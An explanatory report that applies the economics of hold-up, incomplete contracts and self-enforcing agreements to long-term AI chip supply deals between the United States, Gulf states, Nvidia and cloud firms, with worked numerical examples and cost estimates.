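# Hold-up problems in long-term compute supply agreements between states and firms

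## What compute supply agreements are and how hold-up arises

A compute supply agreement is a long-term deal that exchanges access to advanced AI chips for money, electricity, building sites and political alignment. Compute means processing power. Most of it comes from graphics processing units (GPUs), which the American company Nvidia designs and which operators install in data centres by the tens or hundreds of thousands. The United States restricts exports of the most capable GPUs, so a foreign buyer may need a US export permit as well as a deal with Nvidia, and the US government has begun asking for something in return for these permits.

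The largest of these deals began with President Trump's tour of the Gulf in May 2025. Saudi Arabia was to get about 1 gigawatt of computing power, starting with 18,000 Nvidia chips, as part of a wider $600 billion deal, and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) was to get up to 500,000 chips a year, according to Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf*. On 23 November 2026, Washington announced its approval of 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar, and a week later Nvidia said that its partners planned to use more than 200,000 of its GPUs in Israel by 2030, according to Dow Jones' *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026). Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact* (2026) links the closer cooperation of Israel, the UAE and Qatar with Washington to the administration's wish to blunt China's edge in technology.

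### The parties and a typical bargain

Five kinds of party take part in these agreements, though they rarely all sign the same document. For instance, the US government was not formally a party to Microsoft's deal with the Emirati company G42 during the Biden administration, although senior officials publicly endorsed it.

| Party | Examples | What it puts in | What it gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exporting state | United States | Export licences, or exemptions from them | Foreign investment, security promises, distance between the host and China |
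| Chipmaker | Nvidia | Chips | Sales that need the exporting state's consent |
| Cloud or AI firm | OpenAI, Oracle, Amazon | Customers, technical skill, some of the equipment | Power, sites and capital that are slow to come by at home |
| Host state | UAE, Saudi Arabia, Qatar | Land, electricity, money, permits | Computing capacity and an industry that does not depend on oil |
| State-backed company | G42 | Construction and local operation | A share of the chips and a partnership with American firms |

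In a typical agreement, the exporting state lets a host state buy several hundred thousand chips in batches over a number of years. In return, the host promises to invest billions of dollars in the exporting state's economy, keep the chips out of Chinese hands and run its data centres under agreed security rules. The host's state-backed company lays foundations and builds the power supply for a campus that will take years to fill. American cloud firms take most of the chips, and the host's company takes the rest. (In Qatar, American-owned data centres may use up to 200,000 of the 300,000 chips.) The first batch arrives when the first hall is ready. By then, the host has spent heavily on buildings of little use without the later batches, the exporting state has shipped chips that it cannot easily get back, and neither has received most of what it bargained for.

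### Hold-up and the quasi-rent

Hold-up means using a partner's sunk spending to demand better terms. Spending is sunk if the spender cannot recover it when the relationship ends.

*Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) gives the standard illustration. A printer installs a press for a publisher who has agreed to pay $5,500 a day. Running the press costs $1,500 a day, and the purchase price, spread over the machine's life, adds $4,000 a day, so the printer breaks even. A second publisher would pay at most $3,500. Once the press is in place, the first publisher can claim that newspapers are having a bad year and offer a little over $3,500. The printer loses almost $2,000 a day at that price but accepts it, because the second publisher would pay less and moving the press elsewhere would bring in only $1,000 a day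 after running costs.

That $2,000 is the quasi-rent: what an asset earns inside the relationship minus what it would earn in its next-best use. It is the most that hold-up can take. Without the second publisher, the next-best use would be to move the press, and the sum at risk would rise to $3,000. (Klein and colleagues keep the plain term for the $3,000 and call the $2,000 its "appropriable" part.)

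The printer can also hold up the publisher. A newspaper has to come out on time, so the printer can allege breakdowns or heavy maintenance costs and ask for more than $5,500. Klein and colleagues add that a clear, enforceable contract does not remove this threat, because the stoppage hurts the publisher long before any court rules. A buyer waiting for an export licence is in much the same position. Just Security expected that officials who disliked the Gulf deals might deliberately delay the approvals or attach further security conditions, and a buyer would struggle to prove that either was a breach.

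Some of Washington's bargaining strength comes from monopoly rather than hold-up. In 2025 no other country could supply AI chips on the scale the Gulf wanted; the first announced deployment of Huawei's AI chips outside China, in Malaysia, involved 3,000 of them. A monopoly seller can ask a high price from the start, but a host state that has built nothing can still decline and keep its money. If the seller raises its price after the host has built the campus, that is hold-up. Klein and colleagues distinguish the two because either can occur without the other. A printing press bolted to the floor, for example, carries a quasi-rent even in a town with many printers.

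Competition before signing gives little protection against hold-up afterwards. Williamson (1979), in *Transaction-Cost Economics*, observed that the lock-in usually runs both ways. A supplier who has built special equipment for one buyer cannot sell its output elsewhere for nearly as much, and the buyer cannot get the item elsewhere on good terms. Even if many bidders competed at the start, the winner and the customer are left bargaining with each other. Williamson (1985), in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, called this the "fundamental transformation". Before signing, a host state may negotiate with several chip suppliers, and an exporting state may choose among several hosts. Afterwards, each has a partner it can replace only at a loss.

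### Why the contract leaves gaps

Williamson held that long-term contracts are necessarily incomplete, so the parties cannot rule out hold-up by writing everything down. A contract is incomplete if it cannot specify every future event, or if no court can verify or enforce its terms. The parties cannot foresee everything, and the right response to an event they do foresee may become clear only when it happens. Even then, they may disagree in good faith about what has happened.

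*Incomplete Contracts and Control* (Hart, 2017) gives the example of a power plant that locates next to a coal mine. The plant needs pure coal, but coal has many possible impurities and the contract does not list them all. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the impurity that matters. High-ash coal costs less to mine but more to burn, and the contract permits it. The mine can charge the plant a great deal to switch to low-ash coal, because bringing coal from anywhere else is expensive.

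The word "secure" in a chip agreement raises the same problem as "pure". Just Security listed what was still unsettled, or at least undisclosed, after the 2025 announcements: how much control the United States would keep over the chips' use, what physical and cyber protection it would require, who could use the data centres remotely, and what penalties would follow a violation. Better drafting could settle some of this, but it could hardly define adequate protection against methods of theft that nobody has yet invented.

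Hold-up arises because parties have limited foresight, which leaves gaps in their contracts, and because some parties will, some of the time, take advantage of those gaps. Williamson points out that if everyone were honest, a single clause promising to behave responsibly would fill every gap. Dishonesty would also do little harm if the parties had perfect foresight, since their contract would have no gaps.

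Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, call the power to decide what a contract doesn't cover a residual right of control, and assign it to the owner of the asset. If a publisher's contract covers one print run and the book sells out, the owner of the press decides whether there will be a second. Ownership of the chips and buildings therefore matters in compute supply agreements. But a good deal of residual control in these agreements comes from sovereignty, and buying the assets doesn't transfer it. The exporting state still decides what it will license, and the host state still decides what happens on its territory.

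A government is harder to bind than a firm because a court can order a firm that breaks its word to pay under rules the firm did not write, whereas the exporting state writes the rules itself. In May 2025 the United States announced that it would rescind the AI diffusion rule, a worldwide framework for chip exports, days before the compliance deadline. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the United States gave the UAE government and approved companies access to advanced chips without a licence, citing the country's help against Iran and its investment in the United States. Both changes suited the Gulf, but little protects a buyer from the opposite change, since an agency that grants an exemption by regulation can generally withdraw it the same way, and a disappointed buyer has few legal remedies.

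According to Just Security, it is also unclear whether deals made so quickly would survive a change of party control in Congress and the White House. The host state has sovereign powers too, and could freeze payments, return to Chinese suppliers or even try to seize the chips. Klein and colleagues remarked in a footnote that their argument had "painfully obvious" relevance for investors in poor and politically unstable countries, but in the chip trade much of the discretion belongs to the United States, the world's richest country.

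### What hold-up costs

Hold-up affects how the parties divide the gains from a deal, but the economic objection to it is that people who see it coming invest less. In Grossman and Hart's model, the parties can renegotiate without cost once events have unfolded, and they always reach the efficient decision. The whole loss comes earlier, when each side chooses how much to invest knowing it will have to bargain later over the proceeds.

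To illustrate the size of the effect, suppose that an investment of i creates value of 20√i inside the relationship and nothing outside it. Returns diminish because the first 25 spent creates 100 of value, while the next 75 creates only another 100.

An investor who kept all the value would keep spending until one more unit of money added only one unit of value. At investment i, an extra unit adds 10/√i of value, which falls to 1 when i reaches 100. Investing 100 is efficient because it produces the largest available surplus, which is 100 (a value of 200 minus a cost of 100).

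Suppose instead that the investor spends first, then bargains with a partner who can block the whole project. They split the value equally and ignore the cost, because the money is gone whether or not they agree. The investor receives 10√i, so one more unit of spending returns only 5/√i. That return falls to 1 when i is 25, so the investor stops there. The project is then worth 100, and each side takes 50. After subtracting the investment, the investor gains 25 and the partner gains 50, for a total surplus of 75. This is a quarter less than the possible surplus of 100, even though nobody broke a promise and the bargaining went smoothly. Spending the efficient 100 would have been worse for the investor, whose half of the 200 in value would only have covered the cost.

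The partner also does worse than it could. Suppose it could commit to letting the investor keep all of the value in exchange for a fixed payment of 60. The investor would then spend 100 and make a profit of 40 instead of 25, and the partner would receive 60 instead of 50. But the investor has no reason to believe the promise, because the partner could take the 60 and still demand half of the value later.

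Hold-up shrinks as the asset becomes more useful elsewhere. If the same investment would fetch half its value with another partner, the two sides bargain over only the other half. The investor then receives three quarters of the total and spends about 56, and the surplus recovers to about 94. Making an asset reusable usually adds costs, though. The owner of Hart's power plant can gain protection by building midway between several mines, but then pays more to transport every load of coal. Klein and colleagues mention standby facilities and larger inventories. A host state could likewise, at some expense, design its halls to accept other makers' chips or keep a Chinese supplier interested.

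The result depends on the investment being hard to specify in a contract. Otherwise, Hart notes, the mine could pay the plant in advance to build next door. A chip agreement can require a given number of dollars or gigawatts because these are easy to count. It is much harder to specify how carefully the host must guard the chips or train the people who guard them. Hold-up may therefore reduce the headline investment less than it weakens the security work that made the exporting state willing to sell.

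Even a price agreed in advance protects an investment only imperfectly if the parties remain free to replace it later, as Oliver Hart and John Moore showed in a 1988 paper on renegotiation. In an experiment by Hoppe and Schmitz, a seller could spend 8 to raise the value of a unit to the buyer from 10 to 22, before any price was set. Theory predicts no investment without a contract, but the seller invested in 41.5% of pairs. Theory also predicts that an option to buy at 15, which the buyer could let lapse in order to offer less, would make no difference, but it raised the figure to 67.2%.

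*Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (Yao, Yang et al., 2026) reports a game with the same structure played between AI models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. In both situations the sellers never invested. When asked separately what they would pay for a unit worth 22, buyers offered at most 1. When the contract ruled out the second offer, every seller invested. A trade ministry would probably behave somewhere between the human volunteers and the AI models instructed to maximise profit. Unlike the players in these one-shot games, it also expects to deal with its partner again.

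### Bad luck, war and default

A chip agreement can go wrong in many ways that don't involve hold-up. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in 2026 and then returned, which threw the company and the American stock market into turmoil. Hancock (2026), in *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk*, warned that the trouble could complicate the plans of a region that had bet heavily on one supplier. This was bad luck for the Gulf rather than hold-up, because nobody was using the region's sunk spending to extract anything from it.

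War damage also differs from hold-up, because it destroys value rather than transferring it. The conflict with Iran put Gulf data centres at risk, but Nvidia's Ruth Berry said in October 2026 that the company's plans for the region had not changed (Combs, 2026, *AI plans 'have not changed' in Middle East despite Iran conflict*). In ordinary default, a party cannot pay or finds that the project no longer covers its costs even on the original terms. One example is a host state that cuts its investments because oil revenue has collapsed.

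A party attempting hold-up has every reason to plead one of these excuses, as the publisher did. It helps to ask whether the party would have made the same demand while its partner could still get its money back, but this doesn't settle every case. In the 1970s the American company Westinghouse cancelled contracts to supply uranium, on the ground of "commercial impossibility". Klein and colleagues report that nearly three years later the lawsuits were still undecided, and that the customers who had settled had accepted much less than their contracts promised. The cancellation looks like hold-up, but the economist Paul Joskow read it as a sharing of risk that the parties had anticipated, and Klein and colleagues concede that on his reading it was not opportunism. Licences will produce similar arguments. An exporting state might withdraw a licence to punish a breach, such as chips leaking to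 China, or threaten to withdraw it to hold the host up for more investment, and an outsider may see the same letter in both cases.

### Agreements that enforce themselves

Klein and colleagues saw two ways to deal with hold-up. One party can own both assets, or the parties can rely on a contract enforced by a court or by the prospect of future business. Common ownership is not an option between a host state and the US Commerce Department, which licenses chip exports, and courts have limited power over governments. Courts can still enforce parts of a chip deal, such as a cloud firm's purchase contract with Nvidia, but that contract is worth little if the export licence is withdrawn. The parties must therefore rely mostly on the prospect of future business.

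In a self-enforcing agreement, each party keeps its word because it would lose more than it would gain by breaking it. Telser (1980), in *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, states that a party stops if and only if its current gain from stopping exceeds the expected present value (the value today) of its gains from continuing. No outsider decides whether a violation has occurred or sets the damages, and the injured party's only recourse is to end the agreement. Telser (1987), in *A theory of self-enforcing agreements*, prefaces a later version with Machiavelli's advice that a prudent ruler should not keep faith when doing so is against his interest. The theory assumes that each party behaves like this ruler.

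Klein and colleagues argue that a stream of future profit deters a party from cheating if it outweighs anything the party could gain by doing so. A party's quasi-rent, which is what it earns in the relationship beyond its next-best use, is therefore both what its partner can try to take and what the party would forfeit by walking out.

A known end date weakens the arrangement. If both sides know which delivery is the last, nothing restrains them once it arrives. Because they can foresee this, they also have less reason to behave well before the second-to-last delivery, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier one. Klein and colleagues suggest that something valuable must outlast the deal, such as a brand name that loses its value if the owner cheats. The exporting state's nearest equivalent is its reputation with other buyers, since Qatar and Saudi Arabia can watch how Washington treats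 the UAE. It is hard to say how much that reputation matters to an administration that will have left office before the last chips ship.

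## Listing what each side has sunk

A good first step in designing or judging a chip agreement is to list, for each party and each year of the deal, what that party has sunk into it, what those assets would fetch elsewhere, and who could exploit the difference.

Suppose a host state spends 12 on buildings and a power plant. If the exporting state stopped licensing chips, these assets would be worth 5 to their next-best user. The host therefore has 7 at risk if it expected the deal just to repay the 12, or 10 if it expected the assets to earn 15.

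The amount at risk also depends on which partner makes the threat. A user without American chips would pay 5 for the halls, while another American cloud firm might pay 10. The host could therefore lose 7 to the exporting state but only 2 to its tenant. Adding the two would overstate the risk, because the host can always get 5 from the user without American chips and so cannot lose more than 7 in total.

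The inventory needs a line for each year because exposure builds up during construction. The illustrative figures below assume that the host spends 4 a year for three years and that a half-built hall is worth little to anyone else.

| End of year | Spent so far | Would fetch elsewhere | Exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 12 | 5 | 7 |

Most of the host's exposure builds up by the end of the second year, before any chips arrive. It falls once the tenant moves in and its rent starts to repay the host.

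A host can also become more exposed without spending anything. Suppose the halls are worth 8 to the next-best user because a Chinese company would equip them with its own chips. If the host drops its Chinese suppliers to satisfy Washington, that value falls to 5 and the host's exposure rises from 4 to 7, an increase that no construction budget would show. How much a real host gives up this way is uncertain. Huawei's first announced deployment abroad would fill only a small part of a Gulf campus, but a supplier that is small today could have become a serious alternative later in the deal.

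The same exercise for every party produces a list like this one.

| Party | What it has sunk | Next-best use | Who could exploit the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host state | Buildings, grid connections, power plant | Another tenant, or selling the electricity | Exporting state, chipmaker, tenant |
| Host state | Ties with Chinese suppliers | Winning them back on worse terms | Exporting state |
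| Tenant | Installed chips, prepaid rent, workloads | The same chips and software at another site | Host state |
| Chipmaker | Reserved factory capacity and components | Other customers | Exporting state, large buyers |
| Exporting state | Control over chips that have landed | Withholding later chips | Host state |

### What a gigawatt costs

The industry measures large data centres by the electricity they draw, and a gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Jensen Huang told investors on Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (August 2026) that a gigawatt of data centre capacity now costs about $60 billion, of which Nvidia's products can account for $40 billion.

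The research firm Bernstein estimated in June 2026 that a one-gigawatt data center costs $47.3 billion, as reported by 卜 in *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?*. Of this, $32.3 billion pays for 3,557 racks (cabinets that hold 72 GPUs each, with their memory and networking) and $15 billion for land, buildings, and mechanical and electrical equipment. In October, Bernstein cut its estimate of the price of a rack from $9.1 million to $7.52 million, mainly because it changed its assumptions about memory and storage. Its estimates for a gigawatt then ranged from $34.6 billion to $39.5 billion depending on the type of chip, with Nvidia's the most expensive, according to 金融界's *伯恩斯坦：1GW数据中心资本开支约346亿至395亿美元* (2026).

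Some of the disagreement may come from different units. Bernstein counts all the electricity that enters the site, and only about 78% of it reaches the racks. Per gigawatt at the racks, its June estimate would come to about $60 billion, the same as Huang's. Epoch AI, a research group, counts server power. Its earlier estimate was $44 billion per gigawatt, of which $30 billion was computing hardware.

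These estimates agree much more closely on how the money is divided, with about two thirds going to chips and the equipment around them. The GPUs alone account for about 30% of the cost of the whole site. At $55,000 each, the 72 GPUs in a rack cost just under $4 million, less than half the price of the rack in Bernstein's June estimate.

A host that leaves the racks to its tenant pays for the remaining third and often for a power plant too. A McKinsey model cited in MUFG's *Projected 5 Year AI CapEx Spend Larger than Most Global Economies* (2025) assumes $2.2 billion to $3.2 billion per gigawatt for generation and transmission. Adding this to Bernstein's $15 billion gives $17 billion to $18 billion per gigawatt. If the 12 in the example meant $12 billion, it would pay for about two thirds of a gigawatt.

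A real figure for the 5 is harder to estimate. Power equipment should hold its value best. The Information has reported long waits for gas turbines and rising prices at the manufacturer GE Vernova, so a host could probably resell its turbines or sell their electricity. Halls with liquid cooling for 220-kilowatt racks have few other uses, so an owner might recover little from them if the United States cut off supply to the whole country.

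### How long chips keep their value

Chips lose their value much faster than buildings do, but estimates of how fast differ. The largest cloud firms write off their AI hardware over five or six years, according to Fortune (2026). Hudson Labs reports that in 2025 Amazon cut the assumed life of some servers from six years to five (*Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes*), while Meta extended its own to 5.5. Brightman, a critic quoted by Fortune, argues that the real lives are much shorter than the accounting ones, because a chip's useful life ends when its revenue no longer covers its costs. Epoch AI's model of a one-gigawatt American site puts the total annual cost at about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven.

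Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* argues against counting on resale. Hourly rents for Nvidia's H100, introduced in 2022, had fallen from over $8 to about $2.10 by December 2025. Newer chips do more work per watt, so a site with limited power earns more by replacing old chips than by keeping them. A buyer of used chips also needs power, cooling and skilled staff, so the potential buyers are largely the same companies as the sellers.

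For most of 2026, rents for older chips rose instead. One-year H100 contracts went from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) cited a different index that put the H100's hourly rent at $3.28 in September, up 22% in a month and about half the rent of the much newer B200. The cloud company CoreWeave signed contracts into 2029 for A100 chips, a model from 2020, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*.

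Resale prices held up too. A quality-adjusted index by Barkr, which has a commercial interest in the used market, was 18% higher in March 2026 than in July 2024. Hashrate Index puts used A100s at roughly $7,800 to $18,900 each. In July, Compute Exchange opened a marketplace for used GPUs and said it had seen requests for up to tens of thousands at a time (SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026)).

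Old chips held their value largely because buyers couldn't get new ones, and that shortage may be ending. In late 2026 sellers reported unsold servers and falling rents, according to The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*. An inventory should therefore give used chips a range of values, revise it every year, and mark down chips held abroad. American export rules generally still apply when someone resells a controlled chip across a border, so an owner in the Gulf may need US government approval to sell to the best buyer.

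### The chipmaker, the tenant and the exporting state

Nvidia has to reserve factory capacity and components long before it delivers. Its supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the quarter it reported in November 2026, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The total is $540 billion including commitments to customers, according to Shilov's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026).

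Very little of this is exposed to any one host, because chips meant for Abu Dhabi work just as well in Texas. In August NVIDIA expected demand to exceed supply until at least early 2028. If it does, the company could resell a cancelled order almost at once, though the unsold servers make that less certain. NVIDIA is most exposed when it makes a product for buyers it can supply only if a single licensing decision allows it. In early 2025 a new American licence requirement left it with stocks of the H20, a chip it had designed for China under earlier export rules. It took a $4.5 billion charge for those stocks and the related purchase obligations (Game Industry Library (2025)).

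A tenant's exposure depends first on who owns the racks. If the tenant owns them, it has invested about twice as much in the building as the landlord. If the tenant rents them, it may still have paid in advance. SemiAnalysis found AI developers signing contracts of more than four years and prepaying over 20%, which is more than a year's rent on a five-year contract. A tenant that wanted to leave would also need to find capacity elsewhere, and in March 2026 customers had already booked all the new capacity due before August or September.

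The tenant uses the site to train models or answer customers' requests, and moving these workloads takes engineering time and may interrupt service. The tenant doesn't lose its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, by leaving, because it can copy them to another country over a network. But someone in the host country could also take a copy, and the damage might exceed the value of all the chips on the site. The usual subtraction doesn't include this risk, so the inventory should list it separately.

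The exporting state may have spent no money, but it has given up the power to withhold the chips. Once they have landed, it can threaten only to withhold the next ones. The host could then relax its security, or ask for something extra in return for continuing to admit inspectors. A strong market for used chips increases the exporting state's risk, because smugglers would pay more for them. But the risk falls as the chips age. A Vera Rubin rack, which Nvidia began shipping in August 2026, performs 3.5 times as many calculations per second as a rack of the previous generation, on Bernstein's figures, so chips that leak after several years are worth much less to a rival.

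### How chips differ from gas

Natural gas offers the longest record of bargains like these, but gas assets and chips expose their owners to hold-up at different times. A pipeline cannot be moved, connects one field to one group of customers, and has almost no other use, though it can last for decades. Nearly its whole cost is exposed on the day it opens, and the exposure shrinks slowly over the many years it takes to earn the money back. Racks of chips can be flown elsewhere, so their owner risks only the cost of moving them and the income lost while they are idle. Even that risk is short-lived, because the chips lose most of their value within about five years.

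The campus around the chips is more like the pipeline. NVIDIA told investors that a planned 4.25-gigawatt site in the United States could go through several generations of chips over 20 years. If chips last five years, a host needs four generations to use such a site fully, so it must return to the exporting state three times after the first delivery. Each time, the host has already sunk its investment in the site, and the exporting state has not yet given up the new chips. A pipeline needs maintenance, but its owner doesn't depend on a foreign government to replace it every five years.

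Gas is also a flow, and customers burn it more or less as it arrives. If the seller shuts the valve, factories and power stations start to close once stored gas runs out. Delivered chips are a stock that keeps working. Suppose a host expects 100,000 chips in four equal yearly batches, each of which works for five years. If the exporting state stops after the second batch, the host still has 50,000 working chips until the end of year 5 and 25,000 in year 6. It will fall behind competitors with newer hardware, but it has years to find another supplier or wait for a different president.

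Exposure in a chip deal shifts between the two sides over time. The host is most exposed just before a delivery, when its data halls are ready but empty. Once the chips arrive, the exporting state becomes the more exposed side, because it has given up control of them and may still be waiting for investment that the host promised. The host becomes more exposed again as the chips age and it needs replacements. Gas buyers and sellers pay and deliver month by month, so apart from spending on infrastructure, neither side commits much before the other does.

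This changes if the host rents computing power instead of owning the chips. An American cloud firm can close an account in minutes, so a ministry or company that relies on the account is about as exposed to a cutoff as a gas customer with no storage. In Qatar, where American-owned data centres may use up to two thirds of the approved chips, most of the computing capacity could be rented this way.

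### What a host can demand from its tenant

In a compute agreement, the host supplies the tenant with electricity. The racks stop within moments if the supply fails, so a host that controls the power plant is in much the same position as a gas exporter.

Power is a small part of a data centre's cost, which gives the host room to raise the price of electricity. Bernstein estimates that, at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $1.3 billion a year in electricity, compared with $7.9 billion in depreciation. Doubling the electricity price would raise the combined cost by only about 14%.

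The most the host could extract depends on how much leaving would cost the tenant. Suppose the tenant owns racks worth $32.3 billion that last six years, and moving them would leave them idle for one year. The move would waste about $5.4 billion of their value. The host could take nearly that much by raising the price of electricity from 15 cents per kilowatt-hour to about 25, which would add $0.9 billion to the tenant's bill each year for six years. The tenant would lose at least as much by leaving. In a shortage like that of mid-2026, the host could ask for even more, because an idle year would cost the tenant more in lost rent than in depreciation.

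A long-term electricity contract can fix the price, but a host government can get the same money through taxes. A yearly levy of 3% on the purchase price of the racks would raise nearly $1 billion. Data centres are often vulnerable because they start out with tax privileges, and a government that grants an exemption to attract a tenant can remove it once the tenant has installed its chips. In the United States, for example, Epoch AI's cost model sets sales tax at zero because most states exempt data-centre equipment.

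A host might demand access instead of money, such as a share of the computing time for its own companies, entry to the data halls for its officials, or a look at customers' data. Refusing would expose the tenant to a threat from the host, but agreeing could breach the security terms attached to its export licence and expose it to a threat from the exporting state.

The host state has less leverage over its tenant as the chips approach replacement, because the tenant can install the next generation somewhere else. American landlords already face this problem. Moody's reports in *Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk* (2026) that data-centre leases in the United States used to run for 10 to 15 years, but AI tenants now want shorter terms that match the life of their equipment, with options to renew. Landlords often need a separate financial backstop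 before they will build on those terms. A host state that accepts the same terms without a backstop has built a 20-year site for a tenant committed for about five years.

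## Checking that each side gains by keeping the deal

An inventory of sunk investments shows the most that one party could take from another. Whether the taker would gain overall depends on what it would lose afterwards. A compute supply agreement is self-enforcing if, at every date, no party could gain more by breaking it than the present value of the future benefits it would forfeit plus the value of any hostage it would lose. A hostage is something valuable that a party puts at risk and loses if it breaks the agreement.

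### The test

When conditions stay the same from year to year, the test is

G ≤ δ/(1 − δ) × b + H

- G is the breach gain, which is what the party gets at once by breaking the agreement.
- b is the yearly benefit: what the party earns from a year of cooperation, minus its outside option (the best it could do if the agreement ended).
- δ is the discount factor, or what a benefit one year away is worth today as a fraction of the same benefit now.
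- H is the value of the hostage.

The term δ/(1 − δ) is today's value of receiving one unit of benefit every year, starting next year. A benefit of b is worth δb today if it arrives next year and δ²b if it arrives the year after, and the endless sum δ + δ² + δ³ + … equals δ/(1 − δ). All future benefits together are therefore worth nine years of benefit at δ = 0.9, but only four at δ = 0.8.

Suppose that a party could gain 6 by breaking the agreement and that cooperation brings it 1 a year. With a discount factor of δ = 0.9, breaking the agreement would lose it 9 in future cooperation, so it keeps the agreement. At δ = 0.8 it would lose only 4, so it breaks the agreement. A hostage worth 2 would raise that loss to 6, which equals the gain and is just enough to sustain the agreement.

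The formula assumes that the stakes stay constant, although the strategic value of AI may rise. It also assumes that the deal has no end date. At δ = 0.9, ten years of benefit are worth only 5.9 times one year's benefit, so the same party would break a deal that it expected to last ten years.

The injured party must also be willing to leave permanently. If it returned after three years, the party that broke the agreement would lose only 2.4. In *The Politics of FDI Expropriation*, a study of governments that take wealth from foreign investors, Azzimonti (2016) doubts that investors would carry out a threat to stay away forever, because installing and removing capital costs so much. A cloud firm with a campus full of racks would be tempted to return for the same reason.

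### Applying it to each party

The exporting state can break the deal by withholding licences until the host pays more. Suppose it could extract 6 of the 7 that the host had at risk in the earlier example. It would then lose the host's later investment and the host's cooperation against China.

The host would gain most by breaking the deal just after a delivery, when it can keep the chips and stop investing, or let unapproved users in, but it would lose the later batches. A cloud firm might take the host's tax breaks and cheap power, then leave when its racks need replacing. It would then give up a site and a power supply that it might struggle to find elsewhere.

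| Party | Breach gain | Discount factor | Yearly benefit | Future benefit, valued today | Keeps the deal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exporting state | 6 | 0.8 | 1 | 4 | No |
| Host state | 8 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 13.5 | Yes |
| Cloud firm | 3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 4.5 | Yes |

By breaking the deal, these parties would together lose 22 and gain 17, but the deal still fails because the exporting state can end it alone. The deal lasts only if each party that can end it has more to lose than to gain by doing so.

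The host has benefit to spare, however, and could pay the exporting state 0.5 a year. That would raise the exporting state's future benefit to 6, equal to its breach gain, and leave the host with 9, still above its breach gain of 8. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (2002) proved a general version of this in *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm*, which studies informal agreements that the parties keep because they value the future relationship. If two parties have the same interest rate, a fixed regular payment can make both willing to comply as long as their combined breach gain is no larger than their combined future benefit.

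The host and the exporting state probably discount the future differently, which makes such payments expensive. At the discount factors in the table, paying 0.5 a year costs the host 4.5 in today's money but is worth only 2 to the exporting state. If the exporting state instead placed a hostage worth 2, that would close the same gap, and the state would lose nothing as long as it kept the deal.

Levin (2003), in *Relational Incentive Contracts*, found that the best self-enforcing contract can often repeat the same simple terms in every period, so a designer can often start from the steady formula. He also showed that self-enforcement limits how much one party can promise another. An exporting state that would lose only 4 by breaking its word cannot credibly promise the host a reward that costs it 5 to deliver, however good the host's security is. When one party cannot observe the other's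 effort, the best contract has just two levels of payment. The gap between the highest and lowest payment tempts the parties to renege, so they do best to make the gap as wide as self-enforcement allows and base the payment on a single pass mark. For a security audit, this favours releasing a reward in full or withholding it over a finely graded scale.

### How prices and alternatives change the answer

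How much a side gains by breaking a deal depends on the market price. Suppose a chipmaker has promised a host a batch for 11, and the chips are worth 12 to the host and 8 to the next-best buyer. Without the promise, the two would bargain and split the difference at 10, so the host could save 1 by reneging. If the next-best offer falls to 4, the bargained price falls to 8 and the host could save 3. If the offer rises to 11, the bargained price becomes 11.5 and the chipmaker could gain 0.5 by reneging. Baker and colleagues find that, in general, the seller is tempted to renege when prices are high and the buyer when prices are low. Chip rents can move sharply within months, so both sides must gain by keeping a chip agreement at unusual prices as well as at today's.

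The host has far more to gain from breaking the deal if it receives the chips before paying. Refusing to pay would then save it the full 11, since it would no longer need to bargain for the chips.

A better outside option can prevent cooperation even when cooperation remains the better choice. Suppose a party earns 3 a year inside the deal, could earn 2 outside it, and would gain 6 from a breach, with δ = 0.9. Its yearly benefit from the deal is 1, which gives the deal a future value of 9. This exceeds the breach gain, so the party keeps the deal. If its outside option improves to 2.5, the future value falls to 4.5 and the party gains more from a breach. A partner who foresees this won't sign, so the party earns 2.5 a year instead of 3. In this example, any outside option between about 2.3 and 3 has the same effect. Baker and colleagues prove a similar result for firms, showing that a mediocre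 market alternative can prevent an employment relationship that would have outperformed it.

This complicates the advice that a host should keep a Chinese supplier interested. In the earlier example, a Chinese alternative cut the host's exposure from 7 to 4. The exporting state could gain at most 4 by holding up the host and would forfeit 4, so it had just enough reason to keep the deal. But the same alternative makes it easier for the host to walk away. With the figures in the table, the host would break the agreement if its yearly benefit fell from 1.5 to below about 0.9. Whether an alternative supplier helps therefore depends on which side is closer to breaking the deal, and a host that Washington already distrusts has less room to keep an alternative supplier.

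### Why governments discount the future

A company's discount factor roughly reflects what it pays to raise money. In a government, the people who decide may not be in office when the benefits arrive. If a minister values next year's benefits at 0.95 of this year's, has a 15% chance of leaving office each year, and cares nothing about what happens after that, the effective discount factor is 0.95 × 0.85, or about 0.81. All future benefits together are then worth just over four times this year's benefit. If the chance of leaving is 30%, they are worth about twice this year's benefit. For an administration that is certain to leave in two years and cares nothing about what follows, they are worth only 1.85 times this year's benefit.

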